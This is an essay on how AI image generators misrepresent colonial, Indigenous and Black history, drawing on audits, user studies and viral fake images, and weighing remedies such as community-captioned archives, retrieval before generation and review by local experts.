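Writing a prompt in a minority language doesn't guarantee that the image generator will receive it in that language. In the audit by Urman and colleagues, DALL-E 3 and Imagen returned every rewritten prompt in English, whatever language the researchers had used. GPT-Image returned 52.6% of its rewritten prompts in languages other than English. The audit's prompts for the United Kingdom were all in English, so it doesn't show what would happen to a Welsh prompt. If a system treated Welsh as DALL-E 3 and Imagen treated the languages in the audit, it would generate the picture from an English translation.

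Translation could introduce new errors. The writer Owen M. Edwards, whose 1906 account of the Welsh Not is the best known, called it a *tocyn*. This can mean "token", but in modern Welsh it usually means "ticket". A child with a ticket on a string around the neck would look like a wartime evacuee.

The language of a prompt can affect the picture even without a rewriter. *SoS* found that one model drew trees in more than two-thirds of its pictures for Finnish prompts. A Welsh prompt could, for example, add mountains, even if it described the same classroom as an English one. To measure this, a researcher would have to compare many pictures from both prompts, with and without rewriting.

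### Turning testimony into pictures

If much of the evidence is testimony, researchers can generate pictures directly from what people remember. Park, Koo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What Gets Lost When Memory Becomes Media?*, a study presented that July. They used 82 interviews with members of diaspora communities from an archive on refugees and forced migration. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the researchers selected a key segment of about three minutes from each.

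They compared two methods of turning an interview into six pictures. In one, a language model summarised the testimony as a single story. In the other, several language-model agents divided the work of picking out the details that had to stay, establishing the historical setting, splitting the testimony into separate memories, writing a scene for each and checking the result against the transcript. Both methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to make the pictures.

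One failure the researchers looked for was genericization, in which stock images of refugees, such as isolated figures, borders and dark rooms, replace the details of a particular person's memory. They base their concern on the memory scholar Marianne Hirsch, who argues that families pass on memories through particular objects, recurring questions and unfinished sentences. Of these, a picture can show the objects, but it loses even those if the model replaces them with a stock image such as a border fence.

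These are some of the average scores, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| What the score measures | Single summary | Separate scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Text keeps the overall story | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Text keeps the shifts between memories | 1.69 | 4.91 |
| Pictures avoid refugee clichés | 3.45 | 3.78 |
| Pictures have details from this testimony | 3.90 | 3.97 |
| The main person looks the same throughout | 3.73 | 3.47 |

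Dividing the testimony into scenes greatly improved the text but only slightly improved the pictures. It removed clichés more than it added details from the testimony. The researchers conclude that the image generator is a bottleneck, because most of the improvement in the text does not reach the pictures. Both methods also included an instruction to avoid stock refugee imagery, so these scores show how generic the pictures were despite that instruction.

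However, the scores all came from an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same model family as the image generator. It may share the generator's stereotypes of refugees' memories and so have missed some clichés. Park and colleagues had it score everything ten times, but this only measures its consistency. They leave evaluation by oral historians and community members to future work, so neither the people whose memories were pictured nor others from their communities had been asked to judge the images.

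The main finding is that splitting the testimony into scenes usually made the text easier to turn into pictures but less faithful to the story as a whole. The paper reports this trade-off in 68.6% of cases, but its figures are inconsistent. The counts for the three outcomes are 59, 24 and 2, which total 85, although there were only 82 interviews, and the percentages imply 86 cases. If the three extra cases are duplicates, the true share is between 68% and 72%, so the mistake doesn't change the overall result. The paper also mixes up the stories of two of its example cases, which is another reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

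Park and colleagues also report that testimony with a strong storyline is the most likely to come out worse when it is split into scenes. This is plausible, since splitting a tightly connected story breaks more connections. But they measured the strength of the storyline by how well the single summary preserved it, and used the same score to calculate how much was lost by splitting. A higher score therefore makes splitting more likely to look worse, even if the two methods' scores differ only by chance. An independent rating of each interview's storyline would avoid this.

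Safety filters blocked some of the images for 16 of the 82 interviews. The researchers left all 16 interviews out of the picture scores, which cover 792 pictures instead of the planned 984. They don't explain what triggered the filters. If the blocked memories were the most violent ones, the scores measure how well the system pictures the less violent part of the archive. The researchers acknowledge a conflict between safety filters and the cultural record, and plan to work on it.

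The interviews are about migration, so the study can't show how well either method would picture a memory of being punished for speaking a language. Its prompts included an instruction to leave out all text, which is sensible when a model might add captions or garbled signs. But in a picture of a former pupil's memory of the Welsh Not, that instruction would also remove the letters from the token.

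## What happens when the pictures circulate as history

In 2025, several history-themed Facebook pages shared a picture of four people below a painted figure about six metres tall on a sandstone cliff. According to the caption, the figure was a Wandjina, a creation spirit associated with rain, which Indigenous Australians had painted thousands of years ago in the Kimberley region of Western Australia. In *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'* (Dirga, 2025), experts said the picture was fake. The figure had six fingers and no halo of clouds. Real Wandjina paintings are usually inside rock shelters, because paint on an open cliff would be unlikely to last. Other posts presented the same picture, sometimes mirrored, as an ancient discovery in India.

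Searches for the picture's origin found only posts making these claims, so it is unclear whether its maker first shared it openly as AI art. Some invented scenes do start that way. According to The Walrus' *Social Media Is Warping History*, people posted pictures of the invented 2001 earthquake on a Midjourney discussion forum, where readers understood that they were fictional. Anyone can save such a picture and post it elsewhere without saying that it is fictional.

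The archaeologist Sven Ouzman explained that, for its custodians, a Wandjina on a rock is an ancestral being, not an image of one. Kirsty Burgu, a Ngarinyin Worrorra artist, told Dirga that it was disrespectful and upsetting to see a sacred being misused. A picture can cause this harm even if nobody believes its caption.

### A family photograph with a new background

Real photographs can change in the same way. Northwest History's *The AI Enshittification of Local History* (2026), by a teacher of local history, describes a Facebook post from an account called American Indian Heroes. The post showed a Native American family in front of a sweeping view, with text the teacher judged to be AI-generated. An image search found another version, captioned "Spokane group - 1899", in which the family sits in a yard with a white picket fence. Someone had apparently replaced the yard, probably with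 an AI tool. The new background removed the evidence of a settled home and put the family in the kind of open landscape that colonial painters preferred.

Facebook posts identified the family as Spokane, Flathead and Apache. In the search results for the altered picture, the teacher found only one page outside Facebook, far down the list. A descendant had named some of the family in a comment under one copy, but people who saw other copies would miss it. The teacher never found where the photograph was first published. This was one search for one picture, but it shows altered copies crowding out an older version in search results.

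The pictures could also end up in training data. A newer dataset built like LAION-5B could pair the altered photograph with the name of the wrong people, and a model trained on many such pairs might put Native families in empty landscapes more often. But no one seems to have traced any of these fakes into a training set, and one altered photograph among billions would have little effect on a model.

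### Invented Black and Native American history

In March 2026, the editor of the magazine Scalawag investigated a viral story about Solomon Fairfax, an enslaved man who never existed. In the story, he spends four years in the 1850s taking revenge on slaveholders in Charleston. Two videos of it had more than a million views each. According to Scalawag's *The AI Myth of Solomon Fairfax, the Grim Reaper of Charleston* (2026), the story appeared no earlier than September 2025 and seems to come from Liturgy of Fear, a YouTube channel that posts almost nothing but AI-generated stories about American slavery.

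The channel's other videos repeat the formula and use very similar thumbnails. One is about a silent, seven-foot slave who crushed nine masters' windpipes. These stories reverse the colonial viewpoint by making enslaved people the heroes, but still caricature them by reducing them to size and violence. Another video, about Harriet Tubman, uses a generated portrait that looks nothing like her, although several verified photographs of her exist.

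Scalawag mainly objects that the inventions displace real events that few people know about. In one of the channel's invented stories, 300 slaves vanish on Christmas Day. Groups of enslaved people did escape together, sometimes armed, in what historians call slave stampedes.

Scalawag also mentions Thomas Fuller, an enslaved man known as the Virginia Calculator for his skill at arithmetic. Blakfacts' *AI Threatens to Push Black History Back Underground* (2025) reproduces several supposed pictures of Fuller, including one that looks like a photograph, though he died in 1790, decades before photography. Blakfacts couldn't trace the source of any of the pictures, so it isn't certain that AI produced them.

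Wise (2025), in *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology*, reports the opposite kind of error on a Facebook "history" page, which showed Nancy Green as a white woman. Green was a Black woman born into slavery who became the face of Aunt Jemima pancakes. The models' default towards white people could have caused the error without anyone intending it.

Anyone can compare a false portrait of Tubman with a photograph, but most enslaved people left no portrait. *How AI Threatens the Oral Traditions of Black America* (2026), an opinion piece in Amsterdam News, points out that anti-literacy laws and lost documents denied many Black Americans a written family history. Those people often depend on stories told at home and on the internet, so they have less to check a fake against.

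Some accounts use invented Indigenous people to attract customers or followers. In *Prebunk* in July, Tereszcuk (2026) examined videos in which white customers insult Native Americans trying to sell jackets, and the sellers then tearfully ask viewers for support. One account labelled some of its videos as AI-generated, and the same white couple appeared in videos from different accounts. One account linked to an online shop whose web address dated only from June 2026.

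The Australian account Bush Legend has an AI-generated Aboriginal presenter who tells stories about wildlife. *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* (Guenzler, 2026) reports that a South African man living in New Zealand runs the account, and that many of its nearly 200,000 followers seem to think the presenter is real. Bush Legend and the jacket videos show that an invented Indigenous person can attract a large audience, though neither claims to depict the past.

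### The US education secretary's portraits

In April 2026, the US education secretary, Linda McMahon, praised the journalist and anti-lynching campaigner Ida B. Wells on Truth Social. The picture in the post showed a woman who wasn't Wells, sitting at a desk with a quill pen and a candle, and a label on it read "Photo by Gemini". The Washington Post reported that McMahon had also posted AI pictures of Susan B. Anthony, Sojourner Truth and Sacagawea (republished in the Daily Herald as *Education secretary used fake photo in post about Black history icon*). The Education Department noted that the account was personal.

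Paula Giddings, a biographer of Wells, thought that even a respectful fabrication undermined the values of someone who had campaigned against false representations. Sarah Weicksel, executive director of the American Historical Association, objected to the quills and candles, because metal pens and gas lights were more common by the height of Wells's career. Weicksel also said the AI pictures were pointless because there were "excellent sources" for all the women in the series.

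PetaPixel's *Historians Lament Education Secretary's Use of AI Imagery*, not Weicksel, argues that all the women had been photographed. It says real photographs exist of Anthony, Truth and Dolley Madison, and reproduces Mary Garrity's portrait of Wells from about 1893. But Sacagawea, the Shoshone woman who travelled with Lewis and Clark, lived before photography, so any portrait of her has to be imagined.

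Michelle Duster, Wells's great-granddaughter and another of her biographers, wasn't troubled. She had already seen a lot of artwork of Wells, some of it AI-generated, and thought Wells might have used a quill as a young woman. If so, the quill is a weak reason to reject the picture. A better one is that the picture puts a stranger's face beside Wells's name when Garrity's photograph was available. The label disclosed that AI had made the picture, but it also called the picture a photo, and anyone could crop the label out.

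The White House has used AI portraits too. GBH's *Founders Museum from White House and PragerU blurs history, AI-generated fiction* (2025) describes an exhibition with more than 40 short videos in which figures such as Thomas Jefferson seem to come to life and tell their own stories. The White House said this made history engaging. Unlike people looking at a painted portrait, viewers of the videos have to work out which of Jefferson's words came from his writings and which from a modern scriptwriter.

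### Denial, profit and good intentions

The Facebook page that showed Nancy Green as white also posted a picture captioned as the liberation of Auschwitz, in which the prisoners look well fed and well clothed, unlike those in genuine photographs. A Holocaust denier could make such a picture deliberately, but a page that wanted clicks could get the same one by accident from a generator that avoids showing suffering. Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, who directs a research group on Holocaust memory, told Wise that such distortions lend credence to deniers. She also warned that filters that block only the Holocaust could make it invisible.

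The same uncertainty would apply to a generated picture of smiling, healthy pupils at a Canadian residential school. Its maker might want to deny that children died there, or might just have asked for a school photograph and accepted the model's default depiction.

The account that posts a picture is usually better evidence of motive than the picture. The accounts in Tereszcuk's investigation begged viewers to keep watching for seven or nine seconds, probably to get the platforms' algorithms to promote the videos. By contrast, The Spinoff's *Who is Matua Kahurangi, and does it matter if he's fake?* concludes that someone built an anonymous X account to criticise Māori institutions and left-wing politics. The account's profile once called its owner a "New Zealand historian". The article reproduces one of the account's AI-generated pictures, which shows men with briefcases outside a carved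 building. This is political persuasion under what may be a false identity, but it isn't denial of a historical event.

Platforms can also act on an account's behaviour without judging its pictures. eWeek's *AI-Generated Holocaust Images Flood Social Media, Causing Pain and Distorting History* reports that Meta, Facebook's owner, said the Holocaust pictures didn't break its content rules. Meta removed the accounts behind them for spam and inauthentic behaviour. The same picture could therefore stay online if a sincere user posted it.

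*Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception* (Brolich and Neovesky, 2026) studied 5,565 AI-generated, English-language TikTok videos from January to September 2025 that put the viewer inside a historical scene, often with the words "POV: You wake up". The videos had 765 million views, but half had 876 or fewer, and the most popular one accounted for about 9% of the total. Many makers of AI history videos say they mean well. Two of the best-known had told journalists that they spent four to eight hours on each video, researched them with ChatGPT and wanted to make viewers curious.

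The researchers compared 1,000 comments on the Holocaust videos with 1,000 on videos about the Black Death. They classed 149 of the Holocaust comments and 18 of the Black Death comments as hateful, offensive or misleading. Some of the Holocaust comments presented denial as a factual correction, using a familiar conspiracy theory about Red Cross statistics. A video meant to arouse curiosity can therefore give deniers an audience in its comments.

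One researcher labelled all 2,000 comments, and the other checked a sample. They didn't compare these with comments on conventional Holocaust documentaries, which may attract just as much hate, so the study can't show that AI caused the hate. TikTok's research tool gave them captions and comments but not the videos, so they couldn't measure how accurate the pictures were.

### Effects on viewers

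People often can't tell whether a picture is real. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues describe a quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments of real and generated pictures and were right 62% of the time. Platforms don't always label generated pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) studied a sample of misleading AI pictures on Facebook, about politics and not history, and found that none had been labelled.

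An altered picture can also affect what people remember of the original. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 American adults 24 photographs for two minutes, then had them play Pac-Man for two minutes. Each of four groups of 50 then saw a different second set of pictures. For two of the groups, the researchers had used AI to edit 12 of the 24 pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a runner's ethnicity. Finally, everyone answered questions about details of the original photographs.

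| Second set of pictures | False memories per person, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The original photographs again | 2.27 |
| AI videos made from the originals | 2.84 |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.77 |
| AI videos made from the edited photographs | 4.64 |

The edited photographs produced about two-thirds more false memories than the originals, and videos made from the edited photographs produced about twice as many. People who saw those videos were also more confident in their false memories. The increase for videos made from unedited photographs could be due to chance.

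People formed false memories even though the pictures in the second set were labeled "AI-enhanced image". But no group saw the edited pictures without the label, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced false memories. The experiment also tested memory of pictures that people had seen only minutes earlier. The closest historical case would be someone who had seen the Spokane family in their yard and then saw the altered version. Most people who see a fake 1860s picture haven't seen an original that they could misremember.

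In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) tested whether pictures change beliefs about a group. They ran four survey experiments, each with six generated faces. People who saw six bearded Middle Eastern men gave higher estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards than people who saw no pictures. Pictures of Middle Eastern women in head coverings had a similar effect, and more varied pictures lowered both estimates.

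One of the four experiments doesn't support the abstract's implication that unrepresentative pictures increased racial bias generally. In that experiment, seeing six white chefs, dietitians or journalists didn't significantly raise participants' estimates of how many people in that profession are white. The beard experiment may also overstate the effect, because participants had to describe the facial hair in every picture before making their estimate.

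AlDahoul and colleagues found no significant difference between pictures labelled as AI-generated and the same pictures labelled as an artist's work. They didn't test labelling the pictures as photographs or as coming from an archive. A fake historical photograph might be more persuasive than either.

Seeing generated pictures very briefly can also influence people's choices. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. Between two rounds of choices, one group saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. Of these pictures, 85% showed white men. The share of this group's choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract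 patterns instead, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The researchers don't know how long the effect lasts.

The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from ordinary web pictures. For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues had 423 Americans search Google for pictures of occupations, written descriptions of occupations or, as a control, unrelated things such as apples. Those who searched for pictures of occupations then associated the jobs more strongly with one gender than either of the other groups did. Three days later, they were the only group that still showed more implicit bias than the controls on a timed association test. The researchers treat that result as only suggestive, because psychologists dispute the test's reliability.

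These experiments are good evidence that stereotyped pictures can change people's answers shortly afterwards, even when people know the pictures were made by AI. None of them tested pictures of colonial history, and it seems no other published experiment has. Hellmann argues that pictures of peaceful, consensual colonisation can make Māori claims to political sovereignty and redress seem less urgent. This is plausible, but none of the four experiments measured political attitudes. To test it, researchers could show such pictures to one group and unrelated pictures to another, then a few weeks later ask both groups about land confiscation and redress.

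### Histories that colonial cameras did not record

Some people use image generators to show what colonial photographers ignored. Hellmann's article reproduces an AI-generated Facebook post that depicts history from a Māori perspective. One post isn't enough to tell how common this is, but it shows that people can use the same technology to present a different account of the past.

Other AI-generated scenes show a past that never happened. Jerald Marin, whose alternative-history account @what.if_ai has more than 88,000 followers, told Tech Policy Press for *The Rise of Artificial History* that some viewers live in former colonies such as Somalia, India and Ireland, and often want to see how history might have gone differently. The account's name makes clear that the scenes are imaginary, but someone who reposts a clip under another name would remove that clue.

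Since 2023, a project called AIAI has invited Indigenous artists and writers from Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Peru to experiment with image generators, including some built for the purpose. *Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity*, a book about the project (University of London Press, September 2026), contrasts "dreaming", in which artists use AI to imagine Indigenous futures, with "hallucinating", in which the model distorts Indigenous cultures. The difference depends partly on who made the choice. An artist may invent a garment to make a point about their own people, but may see the same garment as a mistake if a model adds it unasked. The project is strong evidence that Indigenous artists find uses for these tools, though imagining a future is a different task from reconstructing an undocumented past.

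Some scholars doubt that AI can fill gaps in the historical record. In DW's *Fact check* (2026), the media scholar Roland Meyer calls the idea a "deceptive promise", because the models mainly repeat the clichés of earlier pictures. Jürgen Zimmerer, a historian of Africa, says that pretending to have footage of an event makes it seem clearer than it is. Fakes also appear in the gaps that communities want to fill. Marina Amaral, an artist who colours old photographs, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Fake AI history photos cloud the past* that fakes often show events that predate photography or are poorly documented.

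These objections are strongest against pictures that look like photographs. In their study of refugee testimony, Park and colleagues told the image generator to make illustrations and to avoid photorealistic people and likenesses of real people. An illustration can still repeat a stereotype or be separated from its caption, but someone who finds it later is less likely to mistake it for a photograph of a real event.

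## Ways to reduce misrepresentation, and their limits

Asking for an illustration instead of a photograph changes only the picture's style, because the generator was trained on the same images and still lacks the same facts. Other remedies change the training data, let the system look up information before it generates an image, or involve people who can recognise its mistakes.

### Captions, community archives and consent

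A fuller caption changes what a model learns from a picture. The imaginary agency's captions name Papua New Guinea on 40 ceremonial pictures but only 38 of its 950 everyday ones. If local people added the country's name to everyday pictures until half of them (475) had it, ceremonial dress would fall from 51% of the pictures captioned with the country's name to about 8%, without any new photographs.

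Archives held by communities could add scenes that colonial photographers ignored to the training data, with captions by people who know who is in them. No one seems to have compared image generators trained with and without such an archive, so the benefit is predicted from how training works. The main objection is that a developer may have no right to use the pictures.

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern how others collect, interpret and use data about them. The Native Nations Institute's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) describes the best-known principles for it, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019 as CARE (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). They complement the older FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data that is easy to find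 and reuse is also easy to scrape. *AI Reflections* (2025), from the University of British Columbia's CTLT Indigenous Initiatives, warns that AI companies' bots probably collect open-access Indigenous material, much of which researchers originally took without consent.

Copyright law can allow a use of a photograph that CARE does not. A studio portrait of a Māori man from the 1860s is probably free of copyright, so it could qualify for an open training set such as Public Domain 12M. But Navigating.art's *CARE data practices for art researchers* explains that, under "authority to control", communities should decide how others use material from their heritage, whichever institution holds it.

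Communities may refuse consent. A 2026 article in the United Nations magazine *UN Chronicle* argues that developers need consent throughout the design, use and revision of an AI system, and that some knowledge should never be digitised. Withdrawing consent later is difficult because developers can't simply delete one picture's influence from a trained model. The article's two working examples, from First Nations communities in Canada and speakers of Formosan languages, both concern speech technology, so they don't show how well such arrangements would work for pictures.

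Refusing to share data or generate images also has drawbacks. Cardona-Rivera, Alladin and colleagues describe a "paradox of participation" in *Indigenous Futures in Generative Artificial Intelligence*: communities lose control of the data they share, but if they withhold it, outsiders' depictions remain in place. In the workshops for *Back to the Communities*, one participant suggested that models should refuse to depict a community that had not given permission, but another, from Myanmar, had tried almost every AI platform and could not get a picture of people who looked Rohingya.

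Withholding new pictures does not undo what a model has already learned from colonial photographs. To stop a generator from imitating them, the developer would also have to block prompts about the community, which would prevent its own members from generating pictures of it. Some of them may want to, and Rauh, Pitman and De Berduccy (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous (Self-)Representation* that image generators let people with little artistic training make pictures of their own cultures.

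### Searching before drawing

Fact-augmented intervention gave DALL-E 3 written facts about who took part in an event, but words often describe appearance poorly. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) gives the example of an alebrije, a brightly painted carved creature from Oaxaca, Mexico. A written description can explain how an alebrije dragon differs from an ordinary one, but the generator needs pictures to get the colours and patterns right.

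Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gen-Searcher*, trained a fairly small AI model to find both kinds of information for a separate image generator. The model can search for web pages and pictures, and open a page to get a summary of it. It repeats these steps until it has enough information, then writes a new prompt and selects reference pictures for the generator to use. For the Welsh Not at Pontgarreg, it might open the museum's page, copy the token's measurements into the prompt and attach the photograph.

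The researchers first trained Gen-Searcher on about 10,000 examples of such research by Gemini 3 Pro. They then trained it on 6,000 more prompts, using a reward that averaged two scores, one for the finished picture and one for whether the new prompt contained enough correct information. They added the second score because the image generator sometimes produced a bad picture even when Gen-Searcher had found the right facts.

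They tested it on KnowGen, a set of 630 prompts on subjects that include history, religion and politics. GPT-4.1 compared each picture with a reference picture and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four qualities, which the researchers combined as

K-Score = 0.1 × faithfulness to the prompt + 0.4 × visual correctness + 0.4 × accuracy of any lettering + 0.1 × aesthetics

They report the results out of 100.

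| Image generator | Alone | With Gen-Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 15.0 | 31.5 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 31.0 | 47.3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 50.4 | 53.3 |

An attractive picture that follows the prompt would score 20 even if it got every visual fact and every word of lettering wrong, so Qwen-Image did very badly on its own. About half of the total gain came from searching with an untrained model, which raised its score to 22.9. Even the best combination, Gen-Searcher with Nano Banana Pro, scored only 45.1 for visual correctness in the half of the test that includes history.

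Nano Banana Pro also made the reference pictures, using the results of earlier searches. People checked the test prompts, but if a reference picture contains a mistake they missed, a generator scores higher for repeating the mistake than for avoiding it.

Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, also called Nano Banana 2, can use both text and pictures from the web, so Feng and colleagues' view that commercial systems search only for text is out of date.

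Finding the right picture is still hard. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 prompts about subjects in the news in July 2026, choosing ones for which at least half of the image search results showed something else. Gen-Searcher found a correct reference for 43.5% of the prompts, and the best system built on a leading commercial model, GPT-6 Astra, found one for 51.5%. The researchers' own model, Ranger-8B, found one for 67.2%. It uses text to identify the subject, checks possible pictures against their sources and each other, and crops out anything irrelevant. Training on prompts from the same process probably helped Ranger-8B.

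These prompts are difficult partly because the web has few pictures of something that appeared last week. The web has plenty of pictures of many colonial subjects, but a large share of those pictures may have the same fault.

### When the sources are colonial or disagree

Ranger treats agreement between pictures as a reason for confidence. This works for a new drinks bottle, because many people photograph it independently, but old pictures often agree because one was copied from another. If an image search for the Welsh Not returned six modern drawings of a girl with a large board around her neck and two museum photographs of small tokens, the drawings would agree with each other but be wrong for Pontgarreg. Ranger might still choose a museum's photograph, because it also uses text from the page each picture came from.

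Another method could favour whichever account it finds first. *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ORIG, a system in which a language model keeps a new piece of text only if it is consistent with what the system has already collected. If the first pages about a school came from the mission that ran it, the model might discard a former pupil's testimony that contradicted them.

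The tests used so far would not reveal either problem. Li and colleagues dropped any subject whose apparently correct pictures showed two or more different things, and Tian and colleagues removed ambiguous prompts. Both decisions give each prompt the single right answer that scoring needs, but they also exclude most contested history.

A system that keeps both accounts might blend them. *Does More Retrieved Evidence Help Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Diffusion Language Models?* (2026) shows how a language model given two conflicting documents can combine parts of each into an answer that matches neither. That work is about text, but an image generator could make the same kind of error, for example by putting the two-foot token from Llandysul around the neck of a boy at Pontgarreg.

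Searching for reference images can make a generated picture more accurate while strengthening a colonial viewpoint. *Unify-Agent* (2026) describes a system that looked for "authentic historical portraits" of a man known for his pince-nez glasses and found his face at several ages. But a European photographer may have staged the only surviving photograph of a colonised person. A generator that uses that photograph as a reference will get the face right and may also copy the pose and the props.

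The system could report that its sources conflict and draw a separate picture from each, with the source named underneath. None of these four search systems seems to do this.

### What people noticed and automatic checks missed

The researchers behind *Back to the Communities* began by listing elements of culture, from clothing to greetings, and planned to turn the list into an automatic benchmark. They dropped the plan after holding online workshops with 34 people, where experts in culture warned them that no single test could suit every community. They developed a six-step method instead:

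1. Evaluators write a short statement about who they are.
2. Everyone uses the same prompts, changing only the country or city.
3. Before seeing any pictures, evaluators write down what they expect.
4. They generate at least three pictures for each prompt.
5. They rate each picture separately.
6. They discuss the results with others from the same culture.

Members of the research team and 16 other people used this method on 312 Gemini pictures of eight countries, each rating pictures of their own country. They saw stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the pictures and found about half of those demeaning. The discussions revealed things that the ratings had not. Irish evaluators rated pictures of Irish families fairly positively and laughed at people gazing adoringly at pints of Guinness, but they also described the constant drinking as a series of microaggressions.

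Evaluators from the same country often disagreed. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. The average was 0.53 for the Pakistani group, 0.01 for the South Korean group and −0.06 for the Nigerian group. The researchers published the differing ratings instead of settling each case by a vote, and looked for reasons. When Gemini showed Swiss people in Bavarian lederhosen, the only German-speaking Swiss evaluator objected, while the French speakers did not notice. Two Nigerian men liked one picture of a Nigerian, but the only woman in their group found it demeaning. She was also the only one of the three still living in Nigeria, so it is impossible to know whether her gender, her home or her taste explains the disagreement.

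Rastogi and colleagues worked on a much larger scale for their dataset, PLACES. Over 12 weeks, more than 500 students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab wrote prompts meant to expose failures. A mix of older models generated 12 pictures for each prompt. The students submitted the pictures they considered harmful and explained why, and teaching staff checked their submissions. This produced 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures. One of the Ghanaian prompts was "Gold coast under British colonial rule". Another was for a heart surgeon from the Ewe, a people of Ghana and neighbouring countries, and it produced a picture of a white man operating on a sheep.

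An automatic safety classifier, ShieldGemma 2, passed 55.5% of the submitted pictures as safe. It checks only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, so it isn't designed to flag errors like the sheep. A developer who relied on such a classifier alone would miss many failures like these. The dataset can't show how often models fail, because the students submitted only failures.

Some submissions were pictures of people breaking a religious rule or a local taboo, such as wearing sandals in a temple. Blocking all such pictures would remove some real history. Europeans in colonial Burma often kept their shoes on in pagodas, and Burmese campaigners made this a political grievance, so an accurate picture of the dispute has to include the shoes. Students also submitted a picture of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad, which some of the city's Christians might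 not consider harmful. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how developers should respond to such conflicts. Their method records only the view of the student who made each submission, so it can't show how many people in that student's community would agree.

### Historians and the classroom

Teachers can't retrain an image generator, but they can decide how pupils use its pictures. The table of acceptable uses in the American Historical Association's *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education* (2025) allows students to ask AI for a "historical image" for a paper or presentation if they mark it as AI-generated, discuss how they made it and don't share it beyond the classroom. The document also calls AI pictures of history "fabrications" and warns that they make the past seem more certain than it is.

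Mary Lewis, a historian of France at Harvard, objected to the table in the association's Perspectives Daily (2026). She argued that AI cannot produce a historical image, only a simulation of one. In a 2024 course, her students went to a library to see posters that art students had printed during the Paris protests of May 1968. Each student then updated one poster for the present and wrote about what the change revealed or obscured. One student turned a poster attacking state control of broadcasting into one attacking TikTok, and noted that a single broadcaster had far more power in 1968 than any one outlet has today. Students could use AI if they submitted their prompts and reflected on how using it affected their poster's message, but none of them used it.

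Lewis and the association agree about what an AI picture is but disagree about whether making one is a good way to learn history. Lewis's assignment has the advantage that her students always have a real source to compare with their own version, which the association's table doesn't require. But her assignment only works if a picture has survived. For the Welsh Not, a teacher could put a generated picture of a classroom beside the museum's photograph of the token and John Griffiths's recollections, and ask pupils to list everything the generator made up.

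Pupils can do this only for details that the sources cover. Waddington (2026) warns in *The Presence of Absence* that AI mistakes are visible mainly to people who already know the subject. In Waddington's nine-week seminar series at the University of Leeds, students test AI output against historians' work. Asking the system to explain itself is not a reliable check. In April 2026, ChatGPT refused to draw a German soldier in 1940 but drew one for 1941, the year Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and said that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology. Lewis and Waddington describe their own courses and don't measure whether students learned more than they would from ordinary teaching.

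The association's conditions are also hard to meet. A student may disclose the wrong prompt if the system has rewritten the one they typed. Proper disclosure would include the rewritten prompt, the model, the date and any reference pictures, and companies would have to make all of these visible. The label would also have to stay attached to the picture.

### The school prompt after these remedies

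When a user asks only for "children punished for speaking their own language in a colonial school", the system can't determine which school to draw, even with better captions and searches. *Back to the Communities* recommends that systems ask for more information when they are uncertain, or offer several different pictures. For this prompt, asking which school the user means might prevent more errors than any improvement in search.

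If the user answers "Pontgarreg, about 1852", the remedies become more useful.

| Remedy | What it could correct | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures with captions that identify real tokens | The habit of drawing a large board | The lack of any known picture of the punishment at this school |
| Searching before drawing | The size of the token, and a girl wearing it | The teacher's face, the room and lettering too small to read |
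| Review by local historians and Welsh speakers | Wrong lettering, or a Union Jack on the wall | Disagreement about whether "colonial" describes a Welsh school |
| Showing the picture beside its sources | The missing reason for the punishment | Copies that circulate without the sources |

If the user names a residential school in Canada, a search may find photographs of the building and its pupils. Some will be publicity from the school or church, so an image based on them could show the uniforms more accurately but make the pupils look misleadingly happy. Former pupils could correct the scene, but they might disagree with one another, and a safety filter might remove the punishment they described. They or their families might not want a machine to picture it at all, in which case the system could decline to draw the scene and direct the user to testimony that former pupils chose to make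 public.
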